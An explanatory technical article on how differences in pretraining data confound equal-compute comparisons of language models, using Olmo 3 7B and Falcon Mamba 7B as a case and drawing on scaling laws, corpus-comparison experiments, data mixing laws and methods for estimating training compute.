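# Pretraining data as a confound when comparing language models of similar training compute

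## What an equal-compute comparison is, and where the data enter

A language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, its corpus. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of computation, so people often compare models at equal training compute. They pick models trained with about the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), run them on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers), and ask why one scores higher. The usual explanations are a better architecture (the layout of the network), a better training method or a more skilful developer. The models' pretraining data nearly always differ too, and also have a large effect on scores. The data are then a confound, a second difference between the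 models whose effect an observer can easily mistake for that of the factor under study.

### Two models with equal compute

*Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, plots the benchmark scores of openly released models against estimated training compute. Two of the models used almost the same amount. Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, used an estimated 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Falcon Mamba 7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, used an estimated 2.5 × 10²³. Their scores on OlmoBaseEval, a suite of several dozen tasks, differ widely on some groups of tasks and are close on others.

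| Group of tasks | Olmo 3 7B | Falcon Mamba 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 33.7 | 20.9 |
| Code | 30.9 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.2 | 64.2 | 2.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 74.2 | 4.0 |
| Questions with free answers | 72.5 | 68.5 | 4.0 |

Olmo 3 is a standard transformer, whose attention layers give it direct access to earlier tokens. Falcon Mamba has no attention and carries a fixed-size state from token to token. Olmo 3 scores nine or ten points higher on average with similar training compute, but the difference in architecture may not account for the whole gap. The developers' own reports, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024), show that the models differ in many other ways.

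| | Olmo 3 7B | Falcon Mamba 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Year of report | 2025 | 2024 |
| Architecture | Transformer; three of every four layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens | Mamba, 64 layers, no attention |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.27 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.93 trillion, then 100 billion in mid-training and 50 billion with long documents | 5.8 trillion, about a tenth of them in a final stage |
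| Main data mixture | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematical pages and papers | Mostly filtered web pages, with books, papers, patents, forum conversations, code and mathematics |
| Late data mixture | 19% synthetic mathematics, 20% code, 14% synthetic question answering, 14% reasoning traces and instructions, the rest web pages and PDFs | Adds educational web pages, synthetic text and a small share of instruction data |
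| Tokenizer | Derived from OpenAI's cl100k | That of the earlier Falcon models |
| Learning rate | Peak 3 × 10⁻⁴, falling along a cosine curve | Peak 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, constant and then falling exponentially |
| Length of training sequences | 8,192 tokens, later up to about 65,000 | 2,048 tokens, rising to 8,192 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture of data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes it as a stage with a decaying learning rate that aims at particular skills such as mathematics. The model recipe is everything in a training run except the data, such as the architecture, optimiser and learning rate. Another difference, not shown in the table, is that Olmo 3's developers built OlmoBaseEval and used it to choose their data, a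 practice related to training on the test task.

Much of the gap in mathematics cannot come from architecture alone, because both models' scores rose sharply late in training while their architectures stayed the same. After the main stage, which used about 98% of its training tokens, Olmo 3 7B scored 23.3 in mathematics, ten points below the finished Falcon Mamba. Mid-training raised the score to 59.8, and the long-document stage then lowered it by about five points. Falcon Mamba made a similar jump on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Zuo and colleagues measured 21.8 before the final stage and 52.5 after it. In both cases the learning rate fell while the data mixture changed, so the new data do not fully explain either jump. When Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with recurrent ones and trained on nearly the same data, the model scored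 55.1 in mathematics, half a point above Olmo 3.

Two near-zero scores also widen the code gap. Falcon Mamba scored 0.1 on HumanEval and 0.2 on BigCodeBench but 37.5 on MBPP, though all three benchmarks require short Python programs. The near-zero scores look more like a mismatch between the model's output and the scoring script than an inability to program. Without those two benchmarks, the averages are 26.6 and 20.3, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 6.

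Architecture could plausibly explain one difference between Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba. On RULER, which tests whether a model can retrieve information from a long prompt, Olmo 3 scored 94.9 and Falcon Mamba 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, a length well within what both had met in training. Theory predicts a weakness of this kind because Falcon Mamba's fixed-size state limits how much it can copy or recall. Even so, a comparison of these two models alone is weak evidence that architecture caused the gap. Merrill and colleagues warn that different datasets and token budgets make direct comparisons among their baselines "less meaningful for evaluating architecture choices".

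### How people estimate compute, and why they compare by it

The compute figures come from a rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting operations. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. For Falcon Mamba:

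C = 6 × (7.27 × 10⁹) × (5.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

With 6.8 billion parameters and 6.08 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 also comes to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly below the 2.6 × 10²³ that Merrill and colleagues list. The formula is too rough to distinguish the two models' compute. It also does not account for what the tokens contain, so a token of spam adds as much to the total as a token of a textbook.

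Compute became the usual basis for comparing models because of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along smooth power laws as parameters, tokens or compute grew. Doubling the parameters, with enough text, reduced the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison, and varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

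Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The term E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few tokens. The fits implied that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. After that, it was natural to treat compute as the budget and ask how well a model's developer had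 used it.

In these formulas, D is the number of tokens, and no term describes what the tokens are. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on one corpus, WebText2, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and they reported their fitted values as specific to it. They tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, and found a roughly constant offset in loss, but they did not vary the training text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, E should equal the entropy of natural text, which also depends on the text chosen.

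*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically study scaling laws with architecture and training data held constant. As an illustration, it points out that the formula would count a trillion repetitions of the token "the" as a full trillion tokens of training data. A more realistic example comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which re-examines models trained on two ordinary web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4 text, the two corpora gave the same curve relating loss to score on one task, but RedPajama looked better on another. When loss was measured on program code instead, C4 looked better on that second task. A scaling law can therefore support predictions about more compute on the same data, but it doesn't justify attributing a gap between two models trained on different data to their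 architectures.

### Data as a confound

Architecture and data differ together because the same people choose both at about the same time. A developer's resources, experience and taste shape both the network and the corpus. The date also affects both, since a team starting in 2025 can use filtering methods, synthetic text and architectural ideas that a team in 2023 did not have.

```
                          ┌──► architecture ──┐
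developer, release date ──┤                   ├──► score
                          └──► data ──────────┘
```

The arrows mean "influences". Someone who wants to know what architecture does to the score is after the upper right arrow. A comparison of two released models also picks up the other route, from architecture back to the developer, down to the data and on to the score. Matching compute leaves that route open. Training both architectures on the same data closes it. In symbols,

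score gap = effect of architecture + effect of data + effect of the rest of the recipe + noise,

and a single pair of models gives one number for the left side and none for the terms on the right. More pairs help against noise, which differs from run to run. They do not help against a confound if the developers who favour one architecture also tend to have the better data, because the error then points the same way every time.

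The sum is a simplification, since the same text may help one architecture more than another. Zuo and colleagues put a little instruction data into Falcon Mamba's final stage partly because they found that it improved retrieval from the prompt, a known weakness of the architecture. In such a case, the architecture also influences the choice of data. The benefit counts as the architecture's if the claim is that Mamba does well when its developers tailor the data to it, but not if the claim is that Mamba learns more from a given corpus.

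### When the effect of data belongs in the comparison

For many purposes, data are not a confound. A company choosing between Olmo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B gets each model with all the effects of its training. If mid-training made Olmo 3 better at mathematics, the company benefits just as much as it would if attention were the cause, and correcting for data would only mislead it. The company needs a benchmark that resembles its own work. Falcon Mamba leads by 12 points on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and by almost 7 on Jeopardy questions, so the overall average may favor the wrong model for some buyers. A gain that comes only from familiarity with a benchmark's format is of little use to any of them.

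By contrast, an engineer choosing an architecture for the next model needs a comparison that excludes the effect of data. The engineer will supply the training data, so whatever Olmo 3's corpus contributed to its performance won't carry over to the new model.

For claims about developers or about scale, the effect of data is a confound only in some cases. Choosing and cleaning text is a large part of a developer's skill, so a ranking of developers should include it but exclude points gained from leaked test questions. A forecast of the gains from ten times the compute can include the effect of data only if the forecaster expects to find much more text of the same quality.

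### The problem in 2020 and now

*On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) described this difficulty using the smaller version of Google's BERT, with 110 million parameters, and OpenAI's first GPT, with 117 million. BERT scored 5.5 points higher on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, and 6 points higher on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese pupils. Architecture could explain the lead, since BERT used the context on both sides of a word and GPT only the words before it, but BERT had also trained on at least twice as much text. BERT's developers had not said which generation of Google's chips they used, so its training compute may have been equal to GPT's or more than double.

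Some of the figures that Aßenmacher and Heumann collected allow a rough separation of the effect of the data from that of the model. The large XLNet, which had a different training objective from BERT and almost ten times as much text as the large BERT, beat it by 9.8 points on the RACE reading test. A small XLNet trained on the same text as the small BERT led by only 1.1. On SQuAD 2.0, another reading test, the corresponding leads were 6.9 and 5.0. With equal text, XLNet's advantage mostly disappeared on RACE but not on SQuAD 2.0, though the two comparisons involve models of different sizes. Aßenmacher and Heumann proposed that nobody should call an architecture superior without stating the training time and the size, quality and domain of the corpus. They also asked for a benchmark corpus for pretraining, to match the existing shared benchmark tasks.

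In 2020 the visible difference between corpora was the amount of text, 13 gigabytes against 126 for the two large models. The more recent Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba saw nearly the same number of tokens, but their corpora differ in filtering, synthetic text and the late mixture, which are harder to put in a table. Disclosure remains poor. BERT's developers named their sources, although one of them, the BooksCorpus, was no longer available for download. According to Ettinger and colleagues, work on reinforcement learning builds mostly on open-weight models that "do not reveal their pretraining or mid-training data".

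Developers used to fine-tune BERT and its rivals on a benchmark's own training examples before testing them, so every model had some training on the task. Base models now usually answer from a prompt alone, so any such training has to come from the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer and chat data until the late stages of training, partly because such data have an outsized effect on scores and could distort their comparisons of other sources.

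Careful architecture studies have adopted something close to the 2020 proposal. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares 64 models trained from scratch, and all models of a given size share their training tokens, data order, seed and tokenizer. Few people who judge comparisons of released models can afford to train their own this way, so most have to rely on what the developers published.

### The order of checks

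The first question is how far a change of data alone can move a score, because a gap well beyond that range needs another explanation. The next questions are whether the compute is really equal and what each model was trained on, as far as that can be found out. The measure also needs checking, since a prompt format or a tokenizer can favour one side. Leaked test questions and unequal practice on the task can each produce a gap in scores without any difference in general ability, so it makes sense to account for both before attributing the rest of the gap to anything. The rest can then be studied with a statistical correction across many released models or, if the budget allows, a new experiment that trains both architectures on the same data. Estimates of how much past progress came from data and how much from model design use the same two methods. They come last, before a verdict on what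 an equal-compute comparison can support.

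## How far a change of data alone moves a score

To measure the effect of data alone, researchers train several models with the same recipe and the same number of tokens and change only the corpus. Any gap in scores larger than the ordinary variation between runs must come from the corpus. These experiments are expensive, so most use small models, but a few use models the size of Olmo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B.

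### Twenty-five corpora at the same compute

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for every combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and three random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. The corpora include well-known collections of web text, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and variations on them. Some variations leave out one ingredient, such as the code or the Reddit posts in the Dolma corpus. Others apply a stricter or looser quality filter, or blend two corpora in different proportions.

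Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The largest had 1.18 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, using about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/300 of Olmo 3 7B's compute. The tests were ten question sets in cloze format, in which the prompt does not list the options and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds on the same corpus was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most of the tasks. In that worst case, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. Magnusson and colleagues averaged over three seeds per corpus at this size, which lowers the threshold to about 3 points.

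Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to compare the spread between corpora with the noise. They defined the two as

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score,

noise = standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints / mean score.

A single training run can yield many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, but each new seed requires another run. Heineman and colleagues therefore tested whether the variation in scores between checkpoints could be used to estimate the variation between seeds. They trained another 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also fluctuated more between seeds (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

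On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the signal was 0.054 and the noise 0.004. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, they were 0.056 and 0.010. These values apparently belong to the models with 300 million parameters. If the mean score were 30, a signal of 0.054 would be a gap of 1.6 points between the best and worst of 25 corpora. For MMLU, that is still over 13 times the noise. The CommonsenseQA spread is under 6 times the noise, which is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of 25 equally good corpora by about 4 standard deviations.

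### How much noise to expect at 7 billion parameters

Larger models' scores tend to vary less between training runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The last column below uses their standard deviations to calculate the score gap that chance alone would match or exceed in only one of twenty pairs of runs.

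| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between seeds | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 6.0 |

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in COPA the model picks the cause or effect of an event. Scores are noisiest on benchmarks with few questions, such as COPA, where a 3-point lead means very little even though it would be far outside the noise on HellaSwag.

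Published confidence intervals are usually wider than these figures. For ARC-Challenge, Madaan and colleagues give an interval of ±2.7 points around a single score. Such an interval also includes chance variation from the choice of benchmark questions, and two models that answer the same questions share part of that variation. The variation between seeds is therefore more relevant for comparing two corpora, although the table leaves out any effect of data order.

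### Gaps between corpora at 8 billion parameters

*Nemotron-CC* (2024) provides the clearest measurement at a realistic size. Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia trained standard transformers with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, or about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. In every run, 27% of the tokens came from the same code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia, and the other 73% came from the corpus under test. All the tested corpora derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The averages below cover ten benchmarks, five of which have their own columns.

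| Corpus | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | RACE | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 59.0 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 76.6 | 36.4 | 60.1 |
| Nemotron-CC, whole | 53.0 | 47.7 | 50.7 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 57.8 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 44.1 | 47.0 | 76.3 | 36.5 | 57.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 38.0 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser filter | 42.4 | 25.5 | 44.7 | 75.4 | 36.8 | 53.2 |

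The best corpus leads DCLM by 3 points on average and FineWeb-Edu by 7. More than a quarter of the training text stayed the same, so a complete change of corpus could probably move scores further.

The gap also varies widely by benchmark. The best corpus beats FineWeb-Edu by 16 points on MMLU and 26 on CommonsenseQA, but scores slightly lower on RACE, the reading test. MMLU and CommonsenseQA account for about 60% of the average gap, which shrinks from 6.9 points to 3.4 without them. Part of the lead may come from question-and-answer pairs that Nvidia added to the high-quality subset, which could give a model practice at the test format. These pairs cannot explain the whole lead, because DCLM has no such addition and still beats FineWeb-Edu by more than 10 points on both benchmarks.

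Two features of the experiment favour Nvidia's corpus or make the comparison harder to interpret. Su and colleagues decided which text counted as high quality partly by training a model further on each candidate portion and checking its scores on nine tasks, so benchmark results helped shape the corpus. They also did not remove benchmark questions from it, though the same was true of the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu releases.

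A new architecture can raise scores much less than a change of data. *Physics of Language Models* used the high-quality Nemotron-CC text to test Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on its nearest neighbours. Adding them raised a transformer's average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Other training choices can have a larger effect. The paper's plain transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's run with the same data and budget, and the paper attributes this to careful tuning of the learning rate. That difference is nearly as large as the score gap between DCLM and Nvidia's best corpus.

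Mathematics and code scores depend even more on the data. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher when trained on a better corpus of mathematical web pages than when trained on other strong mathematical corpora. The gains were 4.8 to 12.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 4.6 to 14.3 points on MBPP+, a stricter version of the MBPP programming test. Differences of this size would cover all of the corrected 6-point code gap between Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba and a good part of their 21-point mathematics gap.

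Released models trained with nearly equal compute show a similar pattern. Heineman and colleagues put open models into groups of at least eight whose estimated training compute was within 10% of each other, and calculated the signal as before. A signal of 0.43 with a mean score of 50 would mean a gap of about 22 points between the best and worst models.

| Benchmark | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
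|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MATH | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| HumanEval | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

These models differ in architecture and training recipe as well as data, so the spread in the table can't be attributed to data alone. The spread is widest in mathematics and code, where a change of corpus can move scores by more than 10 points. It narrows on most benchmarks as compute grows, partly because the better models approach the maximum score.

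### DCLM and the compute that better data save

DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, began in 2024 as a data selection contest. All entrants started from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained with fixed recipes, so a higher score had to come from a better selection. The corpus now known as DCLM was the organisers' own baseline. It relies mainly on a small, fast text classifier. According to Su and colleagues, the classifier's examples of good text were instruction-style data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It scores each web page by how closely it resembles them, and the whole pipeline discards about 90% of the text.

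A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from this baseline scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the first run used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the second used 7.2 × 10²³, or 6.6 times as much.

The factor of 6.6 doesn't isolate the compute multiplier of DCLM's data, meaning the factor by which the data alone reduce the compute needed for a given score, because Meta also used a different recipe. Meta trained a small model far beyond the point where extra tokens bring large gains, because a small model takes little compute to run afterwards. Some of the saving therefore comes from comparing a short run with a very long one. Pairing each of several model recipes with corpora from different years, as *pretraining progress is mostly data* does for 2019 to 2025, gives a cleaner estimate of compute multipliers.

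### How the text changes what a model learns

A model can recall a fact only if its corpus contained the fact or something that implies it. How often the fact appears also matters. Suppose three training runs use the same compute and 1 trillion tokens each, and a fact appears once in every 10 billion tokens of raw web text. In a run on the raw text, the fact appears about 100 times. If a filter discards nine tenths of the web but keeps every page that states the fact, it appears about 1,000 times in a run on the filtered text. If the filter discards those pages instead, the fact never appears.

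Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of exposure explains part of the gap between corpora. Magnusson and colleagues added up the probabilities a model gave to all the candidate answers to a question, both right and wrong. In small models, this total predicted which corpora would give the best results at 1 billion parameters about as well as any other measure they tried. On several tasks, it predicted this better than accuracy did. A model that gives even the wrong answers a high probability was probably trained on text about the subject, whether or not it can pick out the right answer.

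**Filtering.** A quality filter raises the share of useful text, but filters differ in how they define useful. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores web pages for educational value, while DCLM's scores them for resemblance to good explanations and instructions. When Su and colleagues applied both to one snapshot of Common Crawl, only 10% of the pages selected by at least one classifier were selected by both.

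The choice of filter can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. FineWeb-Edu comes in a strict and a loose version, and in Nvidia's runs the models trained on each had the same average score of 53.2. The model trained on the strict version scored 3.3 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 4.5 higher on CommonsenseQA, but 4.7 lower on HellaSwag and 3.1 lower on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Educational pages seem to help with school science, and a wider range of ordinary web text seems to help with everyday situations. Either model could therefore come out ahead in a comparison, depending on the benchmarks used.

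Even the software that turns web pages into plain text makes a difference. By changing this software and dropping some hand-written filtering rules, Su and colleagues kept 57% more text that the educational classifier rated highly. The MMLU score was 57.5 when they dropped the rules only for highly rated pages, 55.5 when they dropped them for all pages, and 54.1 when they kept them for all pages. The average of the other benchmarks barely changed. Extraction also matters a lot for the mathematical corpus in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, because its pipeline preserves equations and code blocks that ordinary extraction often garbles.

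Developers can also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. A model trained on a fact in only one wording mostly learns to continue that wording. If the fact also appears in a summary, a list and an answer to a question, the model gets practice producing it from different starting points. *Physics of Language Models* cites earlier work from the same series showing that models can learn knowledge far less efficiently without such rephrasing.

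Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite low-quality pages as cleaner prose in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-quality pages into condensed versions, lists of facts, and questions with answers. The corpus contains 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, and the C = 6ND estimate for a model trained on the corpus does not include the compute used to produce that text.

Su and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting pages by training two pairs of 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. In the first pair, replacing low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average benchmark score from 52.5 to 54.0. CommonsenseQA rose by almost 5 points and ARC-Challenge by more than 3, but MMLU fell by about 1. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced errors, but they did not check the rewritten text for accuracy. In the second pair, one model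 was trained on the high-quality pages eight times, while the other was trained on them four times and on rewritten versions for the rest. The first model averaged 55.8 and the second 56.7. Rewriting therefore raised the average by a point or so, less than filtering does.

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. According to Su and colleagues, about 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 1 trillion tokens of distinct text in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. In their 1-trillion-token runs, 730 billion tokens came from the tested corpus. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu saw each distinct text between three and four times on average, while the model trained on DCLM did not get through its corpus once. This difference in repetition, rather than the filters, could explain some of the gap between the two models.

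Repetition matters much more in longer runs. If 73% of a 15-trillion-token run came from DCLM, the model would go through DCLM's distinct text about 11 times. Nemotron-CC as a whole has 6.3 trillion tokens, 4.4 trillion of them distinct original text, so the same run would go through the corpus less than twice. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeated text brings diminishing returns, especially after about four passes. Based on that finding, Su and colleagues expect the whole of Nemotron-CC to beat DCLM in long runs, even though the two are almost equal after 1 trillion tokens.

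The Nemotron-CC paper does not report a model trained on DCLM for 15 trillion tokens to confirm this. It does report an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost half of them from Nemotron-CC, and compares it with Llama 3.1 8B, which matches it in size and token count. The paper's model scored 5 points higher on MMLU and half a point higher on the average of ten benchmarks. This is an equal-compute comparison between models from two developers, so it has the usual confound.

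### Trading web text for code

Changing the shares of different sources works in a more predictable way than filtering or rewriting. If the number of training tokens is fixed, every token of code displaces a token of something else. A data mixing law is a formula that predicts the resulting loss from the shares. In *Data Mixing Laws* (2024), Ye, Liu and colleagues proposed this one:

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M).

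Here L_i is the loss on text of kind i, and r_1 to r_M are the shares of the M sources, which add up to 1. The constants c, k and t come from fitting the formula to small training runs. A negative t_ij means that more text from source j lowers the loss on text of kind i. A mixing law adds the term for content that the scaling laws lack, at least for sources a developer has labelled.

Here is an example with invented constants and only two sources, web text with share w and code with share 1 − w. Suppose that the fits give

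loss on code = 0.8 + 1.0 × exp(−4 × (1 − w)),

loss on web text = 2.5 + 0.6 × exp(−w).

| Web share | Code share | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.62 | 2.73 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.25 | 2.77 |
| 65% | 35% | 1.05 | 2.81 |

Moving 15% of the tokens from web text to code lowers the loss on code by 0.37 and raises the loss on web text by only 0.04. Moving another 15% raises the loss on web text by about the same amount but lowers the loss on code by only roughly half as much. The three models have the same architecture and compute, yet the one trained on the most code would score highest on a benchmark suite full of programming tasks, and the one trained on the most web text would probably score highest on a suite about general knowledge.

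In practice, text about one subject can help with another. If code improved a model's predictions of web text, the second formula would contain a negative term for the code share, and adding code would raise the loss on web text by even less. The formula predicts loss, which only roughly tracks benchmark scores, and its constants can change with model size and run length. It also assumes an unlimited supply of text from each source. A 35% share of a 15-trillion-token run would need more than 5 trillion tokens of code, and a developer with less would have to repeat some.

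### Whether the ranking of corpora holds as models grow

Developers usually choose a corpus by training small models on several candidates, then training a larger model on the best one. Magnusson and colleagues tested this method on all 300 pairs of their 25 corpora by checking whether the corpus that was better at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters. This held for about 80% of the pairs when the small models had 150 million parameters and used about 2% of the larger models' compute.

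That leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Guessing would get half right, so 80% is a good result but not a reliable one. Most of the errors probably involve corpora with similar scores, where noise can easily reverse the order. Magnusson and colleagues also saw the trend lines of different corpora cross frequently as models grew, although they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. They tried eight versions of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size.

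How reliably small models rank corpora varies widely between benchmarks. Very small models were enough on ARC-Easy, the simpler set of science questions, while HellaSwag needed much more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly any small experiment was useful. Heineman and colleagues found that signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well small models predicted the order of the corpora.

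Small models fail nearly all programming problems, so their accuracy gives almost no information about the corpus. The probability they give to correct programs is a finer measure. When Magnusson and colleagues used this measure instead of accuracy, the small models ordered about 80% of pairs of corpora correctly on HumanEval and MBPP. The same change did not make the two mathematics benchmarks they tried useful.

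All of this evidence comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, with a fixed ratio between the two. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter runs used almost 70 times as much compute as the largest of those models. One reason to expect some dataset rankings to reverse at that scale is repetition, since a small, strictly filtered corpus can give better scores in a short run but run out of fresh text in a long one.

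The effect of a change of data can also depend on the test format. MMLU usually lists four options and asks for a letter. In this multiple-choice format, the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues scored 25.9% after 210 billion tokens, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same models scored 37.5% in cloze format. A 13-billion-parameter model suddenly improved on the multiple-choice version after about 800 billion tokens. If one corpus leads to this improvement earlier than another, models trained on the two could be many points apart on MMLU at 1 trillion tokens and much closer after longer training.

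## Checking that the training compute is really equal

So far we have assumed that C = 6ND gives a model's full training compute. The formula counts the operations that a model's own parameters perform on its own training tokens, which is nearly all the compute for an ordinary transformer trained on short web pages. But it can miss half the compute or more when a model is trained on text that another model wrote, because generating that text and training the model that wrote it also took compute.

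### Active parameters and attention

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N should be the number of parameters active for one token. Kimi Linear, one of the models that Merrill and colleagues plot, has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. For each trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 1.8 × 10²² FLOP with the active count and 2.9 × 10²³ with the total, 16 times as much. The active count gives the right FLOP but understates chip time. Merrill and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts training may reach only 50–80% of the efficiency of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The same number of operations can then take up to twice as long.

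The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so a forward pass costs 24d² operations per token. In a sequence of T tokens, each token attends to T/2 others on average, at about 4d operations each. Attention therefore adds a fraction of

2Td / 24d² = T / 12d.

Attention adds little compute in very wide networks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts its compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 6ND and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed count. Smaller models are narrower, so attention takes a larger share. Olmo 3 7B has a width of 4,096 and was trained mainly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention would add 17%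 to its compute if every layer attended to the whole sequence, but most layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, so the figure is closer to 13%. Falcon Mamba has no attention, and its state updates take little compute.

An error of that size hardly matters. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts a loss of 1.981 for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens. Training on 13% more tokens would lower the predicted loss to 1.977, and doubling the tokens would lower it to 1.962. A mismatch of 10 or 20% in compute is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in scores.

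### A second estimate from the hardware

When a developer publishes its chip hours, anyone can check 6ND against a second formula:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, typically 20–60% for language models. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If two developers' figures agree to within 10%, the agreement may therefore be partly luck, especially if the developers used different methods.

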